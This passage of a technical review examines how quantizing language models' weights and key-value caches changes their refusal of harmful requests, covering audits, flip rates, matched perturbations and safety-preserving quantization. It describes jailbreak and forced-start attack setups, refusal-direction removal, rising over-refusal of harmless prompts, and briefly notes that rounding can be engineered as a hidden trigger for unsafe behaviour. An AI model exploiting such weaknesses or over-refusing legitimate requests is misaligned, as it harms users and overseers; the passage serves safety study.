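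Agnihotri and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals. With 300 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 3 to 4 points, assuming the two sets of replies are independent. Chance could therefore explain the changes of about 4 points in harmful requests, but is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise in deception. A further comparison, on 426 harmful prompts with a different judge, gave stronger evidence that the INT4 build refuses less. It complied with 44.1% of the prompts, compared with 35.9% for the original. The original's rate is more than twice as high in this comparison as in the table, which shows how much the choice of prompts and judge can affect the result.

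The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to lose far more of its refusals. At INT4, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. Its score on a coding test also fell, from 41.5% to 9.2%, and 42% of its replies to the harmful requests were highly repetitive, up from 3.1%. In one example, the model answered a request for an insult by looping through variations of the word "insinuating". The judge apparently counted some broken replies as compliance, so the 21-point rise does not reliably measure lost refusals.

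An average across models can also hide large changes in opposite directions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording from the XSTest set. Averaged across all models, the rate was 18.6% before quantization and 19.1% at 4 bits, but it rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two other models also changed significantly, one in each direction.

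Random sampling can also change the results. Kaya lists Prasad and Pal (2026) among the audits whose effects differ in sign between models and methods, and also cites it for finding that safety judgments flip between random seeds and temperatures. Temperature controls how often a program picks a token other than the most likely one. Many audits avoid this variation by always picking the most likely token, but people often run models with sampling on.

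### Rounding stored activations instead of weights

Quantizing the key-value (KV) cache can also damage refusal, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Each layer of a model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. The cache stores both so that they don't have to be recalculated. It takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, and rounding the stored numbers saves some of it.

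Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, simulated this rounding in 11 chat models with between 3.8 and 72 billion weights. A classifier called WildGuard decided which replies were refusals. Their main measure is the share of the original refusals that turn into compliance when the cache has b bits per number:

flip rate at b bits = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

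The table gives results for seven of the models on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The last column shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Flip rate at 3 bits | Perplexity, 16 → 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% | 56.6% | 6.9 → 62.1 |
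| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 7.7 → 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 6.4 → 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 24.6% | 5.2 → 7.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 67.8% | 78.1% | 50.0% | 2.5% | 10.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.5% | 18.1% | 35.3% | 18.4% | 66.0% | 6.5 → 69,767 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 44.1% | 47.2% | 33.4% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 5.3 → 6.7 |

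At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B lost more than half its refusals and Gemma-2-9B almost none. Llama-3.1-8B refused more often at 3 bits and far less often at 2. Its percentages imply that, at 3 bits, about 25 prompts changed from refusal to compliance and about 61 from compliance to refusal. Its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts also rose, from 7.6% to 30.4%, so it had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and the extra refusals did not make it usefully safer.

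Some of the most extreme results probably come from models that can no longer write properly. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B had a perplexity of about 45,000 and refused 97.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts but only 10.0% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. A model that could still write readable text would be unlikely to behave this way, and WildGuard may have been labelling gibberish based on the preceding prompt.

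Xu and colleagues argue that quantization can damage safety without much change in perplexity, and their leading example is Mistral-7B. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, but 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals turned into compliance. That figure leaves out changes in the other direction. Mistral refused 328 prompts before quantization and 322 afterwards, so it stopped refusing about 50 prompts and started refusing about 44 others. Its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, though the large number of individual changes matters to anyone who relies on the model refusing a particular request.

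Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits supports their argument better. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed at 2.0%. Its perplexity rose by about a quarter, which was some warning, but refusals fell much more than one would guess from that rise.

### The diagnosis and the remedy

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the range of numbers in each channel, which is one position in the key or value vector. If all the channels in a layer share a scale, the channel with the widest range sets the step size for all of them.

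Suppose the widest channel runs from 0 to 15, while a channel that matters for refusal runs only from 0 to 1. A shared 4-bit scale has 15 steps of size 1, so every value in the narrow channel becomes either 0 or 1. If the narrow channel had its own scale, its steps would be about 0.067 and most of its information would survive. But separate scales would hardly help if refusal depended on the widest channels, because those channels already determine the step size.

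To find out which case applies, the researchers first round one layer at a time to 3 bits and look for the layer that causes the most flips. They then round that layer again with a separate scale for each channel and calculate the per-channel reduction:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a shared scale)

A PCR near 100% means that separate scales prevent nearly all the damage. The researchers also derive a version for squared rounding error. Since the typical error is proportional to the step size, and the step size to the range, the reduction for a set S of safety-related channels is:

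PCR for squared error = 1 − (average of R_c² over the channels in S) / R²

Here R_c is the range of a channel and R is the range of the widest one. In the example above, the result is 1 − 1/225, or about 99.6%.

A second measurement is how many layers flip refusals when rounded alone. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals, so no single layer was responsible.

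The remedy is to leave the most sensitive layers unrounded or to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, leaving the first two layers unrounded cut the flip rate on AdvBench from 90.3% to 1.9% and increased the cache's memory use by 7%. For Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, per-group scales cut the flip rate from 91.8% to 2.7%, with about 3% more memory. The chosen remedy reduced flips in all nine of the main models, although Mistral-7B still had a rate of 7.3%. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, needed 15 of its 32 layers left unrounded, which made the cache 47% larger.

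These results are good evidence that the remedies work, but weaker evidence for the diagnosis. Qwen-2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B have similar PCRs of 54.5% and 50.0%, and under the main rule, both should have received a combination of the two remedies. Instead, Qwen received only unrounded layers and Yi only smaller groups. None of the 11 models had a PCR below 50%, so there is no clear example of refusal depending mainly on the widest channels. Gemma's PCR of 100% is based on at most three flipped refusals.

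In a 2-bit test, KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, prevented 96.8% of the flips in Gemma, as Gemma's PCR would suggest. But it prevented only 22.1% in DeepSeek-7B, whose PCR was 87.5%. It prevented about the same share in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose PCR was much lower. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the models must play a part.

### What measurements inside the model add

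According to Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili found in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the refusal direction survives 8-bit and AWQ quantization. Kadadekar's later result is consistent with this finding.

Prosvirnin and colleagues tried a different measurement, intended to reveal damage before it appears in a model's replies. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to estimate which words a model is ready to use later. The lens first calculates how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over many texts:

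J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's normal output step ranks every token in the model's vocabulary. Using activations from just before the model began its reply, the researchers counted how many of each layer's top 100 tokens matched a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, then added up the counts across layers.

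The danger score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The harmful prompts were 313 requests from the StrongREJECT set, and the 320 harmless ones contained alarming words. A second score used the same method with 47 words about willingness to comply.

The table compares six models before and after 4-bit quantization. A separate model graded the replies for harm, and a search for stock phrases counted the refusals.

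| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals | Change in danger score | Change in compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% | 0.000 | +0.013 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% | -0.041 | +0.047 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% | -0.004 | +0.048 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% | -0.006 | +0.038 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0% → 0% | +0.003 | +0.003 |
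| Qwen3-4B with refusal direction removed | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0% → 0% | +0.086 | +0.012 |

Harmful replies did not increase in any of the six. The decreases were four to nine prompts, so they may be due to chance. But the internal scores of the three ordinary Qwen3 models moved in the direction that Prosvirnin and colleagues consider dangerous. They conclude that the main vulnerability of quantized models is greater compliance with harmful prompts.

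The evidence for this is weak. The researchers point out that polite refusals also contain words from the compliance list. All three Qwen3 models refused slightly more often after quantization, so a change in the number or style of refusals could have raised the compliance score by itself. The scores might still reflect a weakness that only jailbreaks would expose, but the experiment could not test this because it used direct requests.

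In the most unusual result, the danger score of the model whose refusal direction had been removed rose from 0.593 to 0.679 after 4-bit quantization. The researchers suggest that removing the direction had required a precise edit to the weights, which rounding partly erased. If so, rounding can also weaken a change that was meant to make a model less safe. The model still refused nothing, however, so the recovery was mostly internal.

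### Where the audits agree and where they part

In most of the audits, refusal changed little at 8 bits. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* found no significant change in over-refusal at that precision, and none of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed an effect distinguishable from zero. In the KV-cache experiments, 8-bit rounding flipped at most 3.2% of AdvBench refusals in any model.

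The exception is the FP8 format, which also has 8 bits but uses some of them for an exponent, leaving fewer for precision. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B with an FP8 cache in vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models. One version of FP8 flipped 30 of 99 refusals, and a more precise version flipped 7. The simulated 8-bit cache had flipped only 0.2%.

Studies broadly agree that simple rounding to 2 bits does serious damage. In the KV cache, it flipped 50% to 96% of HarmBench refusals, depending on the model. Better methods can prevent much of this. With KIVI, Mistral-Small-24B lost only 1.2% of its AdvBench refusals at 2 bits. Losses from 2-bit weights were also smaller in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, at 4 to 15 points. The damage was not limited to safety, since the linguists' labels for Llama in 2-bit QuIP# recorded a rise in gibberish and repetition from 0.7% to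 6.3%, alongside a rise in unsafe replies from 7.4% to 13.5%.

The audits' results conflict most at 3 and 4 bits, even when two audits test the same model. Agnihotri and colleagues found that 4-bit Qwen3-4B fulfilled more harmful requests than the original, while Prosvirnin and colleagues found no change in harmful replies and slightly more refusals. For Qwen3-1.7B, Agnihotri and colleagues found a 21-point rise in fulfilled harmful requests, while Prosvirnin and colleagues found a small fall in harmful replies.

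The two audits used different prompts and judges, and only one put five worked examples before each request. Their 4-bit formats probably differed too. Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4, which spaces its 16 levels unevenly to match the usual distribution of weights. The one 4-bit build that Agnihotri and colleagues describe in detail has evenly spaced levels. Neither audit measured the size or pattern of the rounding errors, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the quantization and how much from the tests.

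## Matched perturbations: the size of the rounding error against its pattern

The conflicting audits did not establish whether a 4-bit build changes refusal because of the size of its rounding error or because of the error's pattern. If only the size matters, any change that large should shift a given model's refusal in the same direction, and the audits would conflict because they tested different models. If the pattern matters, one 4-bit build of a model could refuse more than the original while another refuses less. Kaya distinguished between these explanations with matched perturbations, which are artificial changes to the weights that are as large as the rounding error but have a different pattern.

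Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, had already made this comparison for general ability, though they did not test refusal. They rounded the weights and activations of two BLOOM and two LLaMA models to 8 bits. Then they replaced the rounding error with random numbers of the same overall size and tested the models on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. The BLOOM models lost about as much accuracy either way, but the LLaMA models lost far more from the random numbers. Whether the numbers came from a normal or a uniform distribution made little difference. The models performed best when the largest values received the largest errors, and almost stopped working when the smallest values did. The size of the error alone therefore did not determine the loss of ability.

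### A paired test with an 8-bit null

Kaya used three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. By default, it divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest level.

The experiment had two settings. In the forced start, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. This setting tests how easily someone can get around refusal once a reply has begun to comply. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote the whole reply itself. Kaya had explored the free start on 200 other prompts and kept these 400 for the test. In both settings, a judge model decided whether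 the reply did at least part of what the prompt asked.

Every comparison was paired, with both builds answering the same prompts. Only prompts where their labels differ can reveal a shift. If quantization had no effect on the rate, the harmful reply in such a pair would be equally likely to come from either build, and the test calculates how unlikely the observed split would be in that case. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance, but the plan was in a private repository, not a public registry.

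The 8-bit builds served as a null, showing the effects of a nearly harmless change to the weights. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text. The 8-bit builds predicted reference text about as well as the originals, but for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B respectively, only 8%, 35% and 7% of their forced-start replies matched the originals word for word. Label churn was 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0%. The rates of harmful replies changed by +0.7, -1.2 and -1.2 points, all within chance.

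At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Ordinary sampling can produce this much churn without quantization. When Kaya let Llama-3.2-3B sample its tokens instead of always picking the most likely one, two runs of the unquantized model differed on 18.9% of prompts, and an unquantized run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. Kaya therefore counts only a shift in the overall rate as evidence of an effect.

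Churn without a matching net change also appears outside refusal. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score replies so that developers can pick the better one. In one model, 4-bit quantization changed 119 of 2,985 choices. Of these, 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

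The software can also change a few decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured this in two models that choose between set options. Restarts, changes of program and similar differences altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, compared with 3.5% to 5.8% for two 4-bit formats. One 8-bit format altered about 1% and another about 2%, so the effect of 8-bit quantization can be close to that of the software.

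### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows how each model's behaviour changed at 4 bits, in percentage points. The first two columns show changes in compliance with harmful or jailbreak prompts, as the judge model labelled them. The last shows the change in over-refusal on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

| Model | Compliance, forced start | Compliance, free start | Over-refusal, jailbreak style |
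|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | -2.3 | -1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | -10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | -1.6 | +3.8 | -8.6 |

When the start of its reply was forced, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% for the original model. On the 101 prompts where the labels differed, the harmful reply came from the 4-bit model 68 times and the original 33 times (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). The shift was larger, at 11.0 points, when Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the replies.

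Kaya's own labels give a much larger shift of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya labelled every pair in which the judge had marked just one reply harmful, but only 25 random pairs from the 393 in which it had marked neither harmful and another 25 from those in which it had marked both. Each of the 25 pairs sampled from the 393 therefore counts for 2.8 points of the estimate. Among the pairs in which the judge had marked just one reply harmful, Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful 34 times and only the original's harmful 9 times, which accounts for 4.4 points. The remaining 15 points come from 50 pairs labelled by one annotator. The human labels are therefore strong evidence for the direction of the shift but not for its size.

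Qwen2.5-3B's shift also depended on how the reply began. It was 6.8 points when Kaya supplied only two tokens. With the generic opening "Sure, here is", it was 4.3 points and no longer significant after correction.

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the free start instead, and became less compliant. It fulfilled 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% afterwards. Of the 67 prompts whose labels changed, 54 moved towards refusal. The 8-bit build's rate changed by only 1.3 points, which is within the range expected by chance.

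This did not make the 4-bit Llama usefully safer, because it also refused harmless requests written in jailbreak style more often (15.2%, up from 9.5%). That comparison was exploratory (p = 0.017 without correction). The model refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before. The effect seems to come from how the model opens its reply. When Kaya began every reply to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3.

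Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. Its compliance rose by 10.0 points on the 200 exploratory prompts but by only 3.8 on the held-out ones, which was not significant after correction. A developer who used only the exploratory prompts would have reported a large loss of safety.

A general loss of ability does not explain these results. Kaya measured ability by likelihood, in nats per token (the natural-logarithm unit). 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.038 nats per token and 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.144, yet Llama had the larger shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced likelihood more than any other working format in all three models, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate almost unchanged (-0.7 points). Kaya ran no task benchmark, so the shifts could still result from the loss of some particular skill.

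### Changing the pattern while keeping the size

The matched perturbations are based on the rounding error E, which is the quantized weights minus the originals. Kaya made 16-bit models by adding E, or an altered version of it, to the original weights. Suppose four neighbouring weights have rounding errors of -0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and -0.02. The mirror build reverses every sign, giving 0.03, -0.01, -0.04 and 0.02. A shuffled build keeps the four values but assigns them to different weights, for example as 0.04, -0.02, -0.03 and 0.01. A Gaussian build uses new numbers drawn from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the weight matrix changes by as much as rounding changed it.

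The Gaussian numbers differ from rounding error in more than their order. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) used a similar control, and in its 4-bit models rounding turned about 16% of the weights into exact zeros, which random noise does not do.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Original plus E, at 16 bits | +4.8 | -10.7 |
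| Mirror | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Adding E to the original weights reproduced both shifts, which confirms that they come from the changed weights rather than the software that runs 4-bit models. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and -1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, both close enough to zero to be chance. The real builds differed from those averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points, well beyond chance. If any disturbance shifted these models in the same direction, the random builds should have shifted that way too. Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error.

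The conclusion is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its shuffled builds averaged -4.8 points, almost half the real shift, while its Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling preserves each group's total error and its exact set of values, so one or both of these may cause part of the shift. With three draws of each kind, the difference between the two averages could also be due to chance.

Six random draws are also too few to show that rounding shifts refusal more than random noise does. In each model, the real build had a larger shift than all six draws, but if the rounding error were just another random draw, it would still have the largest shift one time in seven. Kaya also chose these two cases for the full set of controls because the real build had shifted, which favours errors with unusually large effects. The intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't include the variation between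 random draws. The controls link each shift to one particular error, but they don't show whether other errors of the same size, from rounding or noise, would often shift refusal as much.

### Why the effect should grow in proportion to the error

A short calculation shows why reversing the error should reverse its effect. For a given prompt, let the margin m be the score of the best compliant opening minus the score of the best refusal. The model complies if m is above zero. (This simplifies matters, since a reply can also change course later.) If the weights W change by a times E, then for small changes

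m(W + aE) ≈ m(W) + a(g·E)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the margin rises as each weight rises. The product g·E multiplies each weight's error by that weight's entry in g and adds up the results to give the push, s. Halving the error halves the push, and the mirror build, where a is -1, reverses it. The omitted terms grow with a² or faster, so they matter little when the error is small.

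A refusal rate counts prompts, so the next step is to ask how many prompts a push carries across zero. Let d be the share of prompts per unit of margin near zero. Averaging over those prompts gives

shift in compliance rate ≈ a × d × (average of s)

label churn ≈ |a| × d × (average of |s|)

For example, suppose each interval of 0.1 near zero contains 2% of the prompts, so d is 20% per unit. If the error pushes every prompt by +0.3, compliance rises by 6 percentage points. If it pushes half of them by +0.3 and half by -0.3, 6% of the labels still change, but the compliance rate stays the same.

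Rounding error can push many prompts in the same direction because it is the same for every prompt, as *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) notes for methods that quantize only the weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the error changed about the same share of labels in the forced start (18.5% churn) as in the free start (16.8%). The changes cancelled out in the forced start, but four out of five went towards refusal in the free start.

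Kaya tested whether the shift is proportional to the rounding error by building models with half and twice the real error. The table compares the measured shifts with those predicted by scaling the real build's shift.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, predicted | Qwen2.5-3B, measured | Llama-3.2-3B, predicted | Llama-3.2-3B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -E (mirror) | -6.2 | -3.0 | +10.3 | +3.7 |
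| ½E | +3.1 | +2.7 | -5.2 | -5.8 |
| 2E | +12.4 | +10.7 | -20.6 | -17.8 |

The half-size and double-size builds fit the predictions well. The mirrors shift in the predicted direction, but only by a half and about a third as much as predicted, and neither shift is clearly different from zero by itself. Kaya's fitted lines have slopes of +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 3.3 to 5.9) and -7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B (-8.8 to -5.6).

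Averaging the real and mirror shifts cancels the part that changes sign with the error and leaves the rest. For Llama-3.2-3B, this remainder is -3.3 points, up to a third of the real shift. It could come from the higher-order terms or from a slight general tendency for the model to lean towards refusal when disturbed.

The half-size error has practical importance because likelihood responds to the error differently. Training adjusts the weights until small changes no longer improve the predictions much, so the first-order term nearly vanishes. According to *First-Order Error Matters*, many quantization methods assume that it is negligible. The loss, meaning the fall in log-likelihood, then grows roughly as

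loss(W + aE) − loss(W) ≈ ½a²(E·HE)

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Halving the error should halve the shift in refusal but cut the loss of likelihood to a quarter.

Llama-3.2-3B behaved much like this. With half the error, its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower (p = 0.002), but it lost only 0.005 nats per token, a rise in perplexity of about 0.5%. Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss that. The loss was an eighth of the full build's, less than the formula predicts. The mirror lost 0.061 nats and the real build 0.038, so some first-order effect remains, which may explain the smaller loss. A curve with first- and second-order terms through those two points gives about 0.007 nats at half size, close to the measured figure.

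### Noise, shrinkage or a common offset

Several theories describe what quantization does to decision margins, and they differ on whether it can favour one side. The simplest treats rounding error as random noise with no preferred direction. Shewale and colleagues write the probability that a decision flips as

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where σ is the typical change in the margin and Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. A decision with a margin of zero flips half the time. With a margin of one σ, it flips 16% of the time, and with two σ, about 2%. Xu and colleagues used the same idea in their work on the key-value cache, treating refusal as a linear threshold on the activations and rounding as Gaussian noise.

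This theory is good at identifying which decisions are vulnerable. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two language models that fill in many tokens at once. Of the tokens chosen by a margin below 0.1, quantization changed 47% in one model and 51% in the other. The theory is less reliable at predicting the number of flips. In Shewale and colleagues' main set of reward models, it always predicted too many, but when they used chat models as judges, it sometimes predicted too few. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, and the actual rate was 37.6%. Refusal seems to resemble the chat-model case. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit error in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. The noise theory predicted too few changes in the first token, and the refusals that broke were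 the original model's weakest.

*QuantiBias* (2026) uses the noise formula to argue that refusal needs fewer bits than unbiased answers, because models refuse with a wide margin. Kaya's results suggest that the margin depends on the prompt. Quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with plainly harmful requests from 1.6% to 4.3% when no tokens were supplied. With two tokens supplied, more decisions were presumably close, and compliance rose from 10.9% to 17.6%. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so few of its refusals of those prompts can have had as wide a margin as its refusals of plain requests.

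In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) reject the noise theory. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and that the effect varies with the kind of decision. A linear version of this effect would turn a margin m into cm + b, with c between 0 and 1. Shrinkage alone cannot reverse a decision, because cm has the same sign as m. A reversal also requires an offset b, or some noise, to move the margin across zero.

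*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested the shrinkage account on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that chooses between named options and writes no text. Rounding its weights moved the margins by an offset and did not shrink them. A straight-line fit predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.1 points. The evidence comes mostly from synthetic data and from a very different kind of model.

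Kaya's two shifts look most like an offset that depends on the particular error. On average, the mirror and random builds did not shift the same way as the real one. They should have if random noise had produced the shifts because more refusals than compliant replies, or the reverse, lay close to the line between refusing and complying. Kaya judged whole replies and did not measure margins, so nobody has yet tested the offset explanation directly on these models.

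The margin theories also bear on whether the results would hold in larger models. In one family of reward models that Shewale and colleagues tested, the share of decisions within two σ of zero fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. If chat models follow the same trend, the models Kaya tested, which all had 3 to 4 billion weights, may shift more than the larger ones that companies serve.

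### Other ways of rounding to 4 bits

Since the push depends on g·E, two methods that round the same model to the same number of bits can affect it differently. Kaya ran three other quantizers in the two cases that showed a shift.

| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | -5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | -1.2 | +2.5 |
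| MXFP4 | -0.7 | -16.0 |

AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift but not the Llama shift. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which is consistent with Kadadekar's finding that refusal changed little in that format. It still changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's, but in no clear direction. Its extra bits cannot explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 uses the same 5.00 bits per weight and raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points.

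One result in the same table is hard to explain if the effect depends only on the exact error. In Llama-3.2-3B, the MXFP4 error is almost perpendicular to the default error (median cosine 0.07), yet both moved the model towards refusal, and MXFP4 moved it further. If unrelated errors had random effects, they would often move the model in opposite directions. Two builds could agree by chance, but Llama's shuffled builds and its GPTQ build also moved towards refusal. Some property that rounding errors share and Gaussian noise lacks may therefore contribute to the shift in this model, although AWQ and Q4_K_M did not show it.

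Rounding errors can also be engineered so that a model behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. Kaya found nothing that predicted which ordinary builds would shift in behaviour, and recommends comparing each 4-bit build with its original, or using 8 bits where memory allows.

### Movement along the refusal direction

As Kaya notes, Chhabra and Khalili found that the refusal direction survives 8-bit and AWQ quantization. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) detected a small rotation of the direction at 4 bits. The original and quantized directions had a cosine similarity of 0.965, compared with about 0.980 between directions computed from separate halves of the data. At 8 bits, any rotation was within the noise.

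Kaya instead tested whether quantization moves the activations along the original model's refusal direction, r. For each prompt, the projection r·x gives the position of the activations x along r just before the model writes its next token. If this position controlled the shifts, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B should have a lower projection than the original model in the forced start, and 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B should have a higher one in the free start. As predicted, Qwen's projection fell by 0.80 and Llama's rose by 0.13. In both models, the mirror build moved the projection the other way.

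But the projection did not reliably distinguish the builds whose behaviour shifted. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian build lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither changed compliance significantly. In the free start, where Qwen's behaviour did not shift, the default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42. Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was -0.44 (p = 0.10).

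The mirror partly explains this. It raised Qwen's projection by only 0.13, whereas the real build lowered it by 0.80. About 0.34 of that fall therefore does not reverse when the error does, which suggests that many kinds of disturbance lower this projection whether or not they change the model's behaviour.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation across 14 builds was slightly stronger, at -0.54 (p = 0.047). However, the build with twice the rounding error had the largest drop in compliance and lowered the projection by 0.33, where the correlation would imply a rise. In the forced start, the ordinary 4-bit build raised the projection by 0.11, almost as much as in the free start, but its rate of harmful replies did not change.

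## Quantization and training methods meant to preserve refusal

Several groups have tried to stop quantization from weakening refusal. One approach changes what the quantization method minimises, another retrains the quantized model, and a third changes the safety training before quantization. The results also provide evidence about what causes the loss. If a model keeps its refusals at the same number of bits when the method minimises something different, low precision alone can't explain why other quantized versions lose them.

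### What ordinary quantization minimises

Many methods, like GPTQ, minimise the squared error in a layer's output on a small sample of text. For a layer with weights W and inputs X, that error is

error = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

where Q stands for rounding and the bars mean that the method squares every entry and adds up the results. Other methods compare the next-token probabilities of the two models, using the KL divergence:

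KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens y of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

This is zero when q matches p exactly and grows as they move apart.

A perfect copy would refuse exactly as the original does, so neither objective works against refusal. But a 4-bit copy is never perfect, and the objective determines which errors the method allows. Suppose a pattern in a layer's inputs is ten times as strong in harmful requests as in the sample text. Because the error is squared, a weight error that affects this pattern counts a hundredth as much on the sample as it would on harmful requests. A method that moves error away from patterns common in the sample could even move it into this one.

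Comparing probabilities leaves a similar gap. Wikipedia passages rarely continue with "I cannot help with that", so the probability of a refusal barely affects the total. This could help explain why some builds in Kadadekar's audit kept their text quality while refusing much less.

### A loss that pushes away from the pre-trained model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the objective but kept the number of bits the same. (PTQ is short for post-training quantization.) Their builds use 4 bits for both weights and activations, a setting known as W4A4, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. They started from OSTQuant, a method that transforms the numbers before rounding them:

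WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

Multiplying by a matrix T and then by its inverse leaves the unrounded output unchanged but affects the rounding error. OSTQuant searches for a good T, so the loss used in the search effectively determines which rounding error the model ends up with at a given precision. This could matter for refusal because Kaya found that shifts in refusal can depend on the particular error.

The new loss compares the quantized model (Q) with both the chat model (FT, for fine-tuned) and its pre-trained version (PT):

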